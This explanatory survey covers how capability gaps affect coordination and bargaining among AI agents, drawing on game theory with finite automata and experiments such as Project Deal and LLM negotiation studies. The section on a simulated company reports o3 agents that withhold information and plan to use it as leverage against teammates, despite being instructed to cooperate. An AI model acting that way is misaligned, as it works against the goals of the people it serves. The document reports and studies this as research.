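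Identical models also disagree less. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the odds of any disagreement in a maze run were 40% lower for two copies of one model than for two different models. If different models disagreed in half their runs, identical ones would do so in about 38%. For different models from the same company, the reduction was smaller and not statistically significant. Disagreement can be useful, though. Grok 3 mini worked well with weaker partners partly because it challenged their mistakes, and two copies that misread a maze in the same way would not challenge each other's mistake.

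Some tasks require agents to behave differently from one another. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of agents running on the same model each name a number without seeing the others' choices. The numbers had to add up to a hidden target, and the group learned only whether its total was too high or too low. If ten agents all respond to "too low" by adding 5, the total jumps by 50 and may overshoot, and then they all subtract. Pairs with the same fixed order of reasoning failed for a similar reason. Riedl found that agents complemented each other better when he gave them different personas and told them to think about what the others might do, so designers can create useful differences without using different models.

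### Failure without any gap

Teams can also fail when every member runs on the same model and agents lose nothing by helping each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) placed ten copies of one model in a simulated company for 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four of 100 pieces of information scattered among the agents. A public directory listed who held each piece.

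Agents could request and send information as often as they liked. A sender kept its own copy, so it neither lost nor gained anything by sharing. The researchers instructed every agent to cooperate and maximise the company's total revenue. A simple program completed 204 tasks by requesting everything it needed, answering every request and submitting finished work immediately. The researchers treat this total as the optimum.

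To find out why teams fell short, the researchers also ran two versions in which software handled one side of the exchange. In the first, the software answered every request, so the agents only had to ask and submit. In the second, it made all the requests, so success depended mainly on whether the agents answered. The table gives tasks completed as a percentage of the optimum for five of the eight models.

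| Model | Normal rules | Software answers requests | Software makes requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 89.2% | 99.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 80.3% | 90.7% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 92.1% | 17.2% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 94.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.8% | 14.4% | 30.1% |

o3 could clearly do the work, since it reached 95% of the optimum when software answered its requests. It did badly because its copies often failed to send each other information. The researchers searched the agents' private notes for terms such as "withhold" and "leverage" and found language about withholding or bargaining in 39% of o3's notes, but in none from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip", although the game had no market and nothing to bargain for.

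The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered 95% of requests under normal rules but completed far fewer tasks when software made the requests. The extra requests may have overwhelmed it, so the last column probably measures ability to handle many messages as well as willingness to share.

o3 is more capable than o3-mini but completed only a third as many tasks. This doesn't establish that capability reduces cooperation in general. Over all eight models, the correlation between performance and chat ratings was 0.16, and with so few models the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between about −0.6 and 0.8.

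Small changes to the rules helped the teams that had withheld information. A bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information sent raised o3's total from 34 tasks to 100. Spelling out the best procedure raised GPT-5 mini's total from 79 to 157. Neither change made much difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already shared freely.

These results show why a mixed team needs to be compared with a team of identical models. Without that comparison, an engineer who saw a team of o3 and weaker models fail in this company might blame the capability gap, even though a team of ten copies of o3 also fails.

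### Older and newer models

Most of the models in these experiments are now old. Wang and colleagues used models from 2024. Davidson and colleagues used models from 2025 or earlier, as did Yadav and colleagues. The mixed teams in ALEM include more recent models, Gemini 3.1 Pro from February 2026 and Gemma 4 from April 2026, but no Claude models.

In the 2025 study, the strongest model, GPT-5, no longer showed a collaboration gap in small mazes. Two copies of it scored 0.99, and the few recorded failures came from the grader misreading their coordinates. They did almost as well on 10-by-10 mazes. When GPT-5 worked with the much weaker GPT-5 nano, the pair scored 0.82 if GPT-5 went first and 0.73 if nano did.

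In 2026, even the best uniform team in ALEM earned less than a fifth of the coordination reward on the hardest setting. Three of the researchers played that setting for up to two hours and earned 18.9%, only slightly more than Gemini's 17.5%, but they used just 455 of the 10,000 available steps. The Cat and Dog results also showed that newer models don't always coordinate better.

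## Who gains when unequal agents bargain or play repeatedly

Members of a mixed team with a common goal win or lose together, but agents whose interests partly conflict also have to divide what they gain. A gap in reasoning power can shrink their total gain, or it can leave the total unchanged and give one agent a larger share.

### Players with limited memory

Game theorists can model players with unequal computing resources as finite automata, simple machines that play the same game repeatedly. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* defines an automaton as having a fixed number of internal states and two rules. One rule gives its action in each state, and the other gives its next state based on the current state and the other player's last action. An automaton's size is its number of states, so a larger automaton has more memory.

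This automaton for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has two states and starts in state 1:

| State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Cooperate | 1 | 2 |
| **2** | Defect | 2 | 2 |

It cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Changing the first 2 in the bottom row to a 1 would turn it into tit-for-tat.

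The model limits how complicated a strategy a player can carry out, but not her ability to choose the best one within that limit.

### Cooperation that perfect reasoners can't sustain

Suppose two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma 100 times. As before, each gets 3 points in a round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other gets 0. Both know that round 100 is the last, so perfect reasoners defect in it. Nothing they do in round 99 can change that, so they defect in round 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each ends up with 100 points, but cooperating throughout would have given each of them 300.

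Suppose both players are limited to machines with fewer than 100 states, and both pick the two-state machine above. The only way to do better against it is to cooperate for 99 rounds and defect in the last, for 301 points. A machine that does this has to count the rounds. The other player cooperates every time, so if the machine returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same steps and never defect. It therefore needs 100 different states. Neither player can use a machine that large, so neither can gain by switching, and both get 300 points.

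A gap between the players changes this result only slightly. If one player may use 101 states and the other only 50, the first can count to 100 and defect in the last round. She then gets 301 points and her opponent gets 297. He would like to defect one round earlier, but he can't count that far, and defecting within his first 50 rounds would lose him many more points. Compared with the 300 points each would get by always cooperating, she gains one point and he loses three.

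Neyman (1985) proved in *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* that cooperation is possible even when both machines have far more states than they need to count the rounds. For any whole number k, if the number of rounds T is large enough and both machines have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, some equilibrium gives each player within 1/k of a point of the cooperative payoff per round. If a million rounds is enough for k = 10, each machine could have anywhere from 4 to 10^60 states. Roughly, in such equilibria the players follow long, randomly chosen patterns, which use up the memory they would need to plan a defection at the end.

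Neyman's later survey shows that cooperation requires a limit on only the smaller machine. Its size must grow with the length of the game, but more slowly than any exponential function of that length, while the other machine can be any size. Players can therefore cooperate fully even when one has far more memory than the other. If both machines grow exponentially with the number of rounds, at a fast enough rate, cooperation unravels again. In the 100-round game, a machine with about 10^30 states could carry out any strategy, because it could have a separate state for every possible history of the opponent's moves.

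These theorems show that cooperation is possible but don't guarantee it. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, and so are lopsided arrangements in which one player averages 3.5 points per round and the other 1.5.

### How much larger a machine must be to win

In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match, and loses a point to the other if they differ. Their scores always sum to zero, so a gap in reasoning power can only move points from one player to the other.

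In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1991, final version 1993), Ben-Porath worked out how large the gap must be for that to happen. The players repeat a game of this kind forever and care about their average payoff. Each may pick a machine at random.

If one player's machine has n states, a sufficiently large opposing machine can identify it and then win every round. The opposing machine is large enough if it has n times as many states as there are different machines of size n. For n = 10, that is more than 10^24 states. Neyman gives a lower requirement for large n. In matching pennies, any number of states that grows like 2.1^n or faster is enough.

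A machine that is only polynomially larger, with n² or even n^10 states, gives its player almost no advantage once n is large. The player with the smaller machine can defend herself by tossing a coin n times and building a machine that repeats the resulting sequence, whatever her opponent does.

Suppose she has 10,000 states and her opponent has 100 million. Any one method of predicting her sequence has less than one chance in 10^21 of being right at least 55% of the time. Her opponent's machine begins each pass through the sequence in one of its 100 million states, and each starting state gives one method of prediction, so the chance that any of them reaches 55% is still less than one in 10^13. But she has to keep the coin tosses secret, because an opponent who knew the sequence could beat her every time with a machine no larger than hers.

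### How the weaker player can come out ahead

Gilboa and Samet (1989), in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, studied a player limited to finite automata who faces an opponent with no limits. The unlimited player has a dominant strategy, one that is best against any automaton. In effect, she learns how the automaton works and then plays the best response to it. In a game like matching pennies, this strategy eventually holds the weaker player to the lowest payoff he can guarantee himself, so he loses every round.

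But when the players also have something to gain together, the weaker one can turn his opponent's strategy against her. He might choose this machine for the Prisoner's Dilemma:

| State | Action | Next state if the other cooperates | Next state if the other defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | Cooperate | 2 | 3 |
| **2** | Defect | 1 | 3 |
| **3** | Defect | 4 | 3 |
| **4** | Defect | 1 | 3 |

Against an opponent who always cooperates, the machine cooperates in every other round. If she defects, it defects until she has cooperated twice in a row. She has three main options:

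- If she always cooperates, she averages 1.5 points per round.
- If she defects whenever the machine cooperates, and then cooperates twice to end the punishment, she gets 4 points every three rounds, or about 1.33 per round.
- If she always defects, she averages 1 point in the long run.

She always cooperates because no other pattern earns her more. Compared with full cooperation, the machine's owner gains half a point per round, for an average of 3.5, and she loses 1.5 points. Their combined score therefore falls by one point per round.

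Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail". The unlimited player would be better off if she could commit to refusing such terms, but the weaker player knows she will always choose the most profitable reply. His advantage comes from being unable to deviate from his plan, not from having a poor memory. A forgetful player who could reconsider every round might lose that advantage.

The result requires connected automata, in which every state can be reached from every other. Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, explain that this rules out "vengeful" machines, which may punish an opponent forever for one early move. The two-state machine above is vengeful because it never leaves state 2. If some machines permanently punish an opening cooperation and others an opening defection, no single strategy can be best against them all. Fortnow and Whang therefore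 propose a weaker standard, which requires a strategy to be the best way to continue only after some initial period of learning.

The unlimited player may also need a very long time to learn how to exploit a weaker opponent. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that defects until its opponent plays a secret sequence of moves, and then lets the opponent exploit it. If the machine has 31 states, the sequence has 30 moves, and every search method will fail to find at least one such sequence in the first billion rounds. In matching pennies, by contrast, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the size of the machine.

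### Intelligence and cooperation in people

Better reasoning makes cooperation harder in the 100-round game, but it can make cooperation easier when nobody knows which round will be the last. Defecting on a partner who never forgives then gains one point now and loses two in every later round, so players who think about the long run have good reason to cooperate.

Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2014), in *Higher Intelligence Groups Have Higher Cooperation Rates in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, sorted people into otherwise similar groups with higher or lower intelligence scores. Both kinds of group cooperated at similar rates at first, but cooperation rose until it was almost complete in the higher-scoring groups and declined in the lower-scoring ones. The extended version, *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos,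 2019), reports that the effect is strong in games where a short-run gain brings a long-run loss.

These people played within their own groups, so the experiment compares levels of ability more than it tests the effect of a gap between players. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, comes closer to testing a gap. The researchers told some players how both they and their partners had scored. Disclosing the scores reduced cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma because higher-scoring players trusted lower-scoring partners less.

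They also used the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. When the two matching outcomes were only slightly unequal, telling players the scores disrupted coordination, because the higher-scoring players tried to force the outcome they preferred. In Alaoui and Penta's model, unequal players coordinate better if they agree about who is more sophisticated. The model doesn't account for this problem, because players can agree about that and still disagree about who should give way.

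### A market run by stronger and weaker agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, Claude interviewed each employee about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Each employee's agent received a budget of $100 and then posted offers, haggled and closed deals without consulting the employee.

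The researchers ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, which was then Anthropic's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. People later exchanged goods based on the deals made in one of the all-Opus markets, but they didn't know which market's deals were real until they had filled in a survey.

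In the mixed markets, people completed about two more deals when Opus represented them than when Haiku did. For the same item, an Opus seller also received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. If these effects add up, an item would cost $5.13 more when Opus sold it to Haiku than when Haiku sold it to Opus, which is a lot in a market where the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer got the same broken bicycle for $38 from a Haiku seller and for $65 from an Opus seller.

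Random assignment makes the difference in the number of deals fairly convincing. The price estimates are less reliable because they cover only completed sales, and the agents chose which deals to make. If Opus was better at finding eager buyers, the estimates may overstate its skill at haggling. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices or on the chance of a sale.

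A higher price only moves money from the buyer to the seller, while a missed deal can deprive both of a gain. There is little sign, however, that the weaker agents reduced total trade. The real market, which used only Opus, produced 186 deals, and the other three markets averaged 199. People represented by Haiku may have missed deals that others made instead.

### Creating value and dividing it

Prices in such a market don't reveal how much each side valued the goods, so Anthropic couldn't measure the joint gain directly. Liang and Xu (2026) could measure it in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* because they set the costs and profits themselves. In 9,840 negotiations, language models playing a manufacturer and a shop had to agree on how many units the shop would order and its total payment. Each unit cost $30 to make and sold to customers for $60. Only the shop knew whether demand was high (about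 80 units) or low (about 40).

The quantity determines the joint profit, and the payment divides it between the manufacturer and the shop. If demand is high and the shop orders 80 units, it can expect to sell about 76 of them for $4,561. The 80 units cost $2,400 to make, leaving $2,161 to share. If the two sides settle on 60 units, they have only about $1,795 to share. A payment above the shop's expected revenue would give the manufacturer more than the whole joint profit and leave the shop with a loss.

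Liang and Xu paired GPT-5.2 with the weaker GPT-5 mini to test the effect of a capability gap. The table shows the buyer's share of the joint profit.

| | GPT-5.2 buys | GPT-5 mini buys |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2 sells** | 37.9% | 35.2% |
| **GPT-5 mini sells** | 52.3% | 41.9% |

The stronger model got a larger share of the profit in either role, but mixing the models did not reduce the joint profit. Every mixed pair reached a deal, and these deals achieved 96.8% of the highest possible joint profit, compared with 96.1% for pairs of identical models. The difference was not statistically significant.

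These percentages don't include the cost of delay. As a seller, GPT-5.2 got better terms partly by holding out longer, for an average of 2.46 rounds against GPT-5 mini's 2.03. If each extra round reduced the value of a deal by 10%, that difference would cost the two sides about 4% of their joint profit.

Patience influenced the split more than capability did. Liang and Xu told the agents how much each side would lose by waiting. In these pairings, buyers got about 67% when they were the more patient side and about 26% when the seller was. That difference of about 40 percentage points is more than twice the 17-point gap between the highest and lowest shares in the table.

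Models from different companies also bargained differently. When two copies of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max negotiated, the buyer got 91% of the joint profit. As a seller against the leading models from Google and OpenAI, Qwen3-Max got only 27%, although it was in the same top tier. A stronger model is therefore likely to get a larger share against a weaker one from the same family, but a company can't safely use general capability alone to predict the split between models from different families.

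### The effect of model size

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models haggle over the prices of real electronics, vehicles and houses. They tested six Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. Larger models tended to get bigger discounts as buyers and higher prices as sellers, both against each other and against the stronger DeepSeek-R1.

The researchers estimated the cost of a reasoning gap by comparing sales between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 with sales in which one side used GPT-3.5 or a small Qwen model. Weak buyers paid only 1% to 2% more, but weak sellers accepted prices 7% to 14% lower. The lower price can wipe out most of a seller's profit. A dealer who buys a car for $8,000 and sells it for $10,000 makes $2,000, but would make only $600 if the price were 14% lower.

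*LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025) found a less regular pattern. It scored buyers on their savings, how far they brought the price down and whether they got the product they wanted. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher than the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash, but GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all scored about the same. The two studies' results may differ partly because a good bargain depends on more than price. Both studies used models well behind current ones, so their results are better evidence of how a capability gap affects bargaining than of how well any model bargains today.

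### Losing a bargain, failing to agree and not noticing

A poor price is usually better than no deal, which leaves both sides with nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that some buyers, especially those using the small Qwen2.5-7B, kept asking for discounts after the seller had named its lowest price, until the negotiation ran out of rounds. More forceful sellers could also lose sales. GPT-4o mini earned the highest profit per sale but completed so few deals that it made less in total than GPT-4.1. Walking away was the right response for some buyers, though, because the researchers had given them budgets below the seller's cost.

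Agreeing can leave an agent worse off than failing to agree. In Liang and Xu's experiment, the weakest group of models accepted contracts that would lose money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, although they were instructed to refuse such terms. The strongest group never did so. These models were negotiating with copies of themselves, so the losses occurred without a more capable opponent. Most occurred because the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn from the goods.

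Users may not notice when a weaker agent costs them money. In Project Deal, participants rated the fairness of each deal from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Without knowing which model had represented them, 17 ranked their overall results with Opus higher and 11 ranked their results with Haiku higher.

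This is weak evidence that people can't tell the difference. Even if 70% of users would prefer the results they got from Opus, a test with 28 people would have only about an even chance of detecting that preference. The participants were also volunteers trading with colleagues, mostly for small sums, and might have paid closer attention if more money had been at stake.

Still, a poor bargain is hard to recognise from the deal alone. A shop can check whether a contract is likely to make a profit by comparing the payment with its expected revenue, and Liang and Xu recommend automating that check for weaker models. But a contract that passes the check can give the shop far less than a stronger agent would have won. The owner of the broken bicycle could see that $38 was a poor price only because another agent had sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65.
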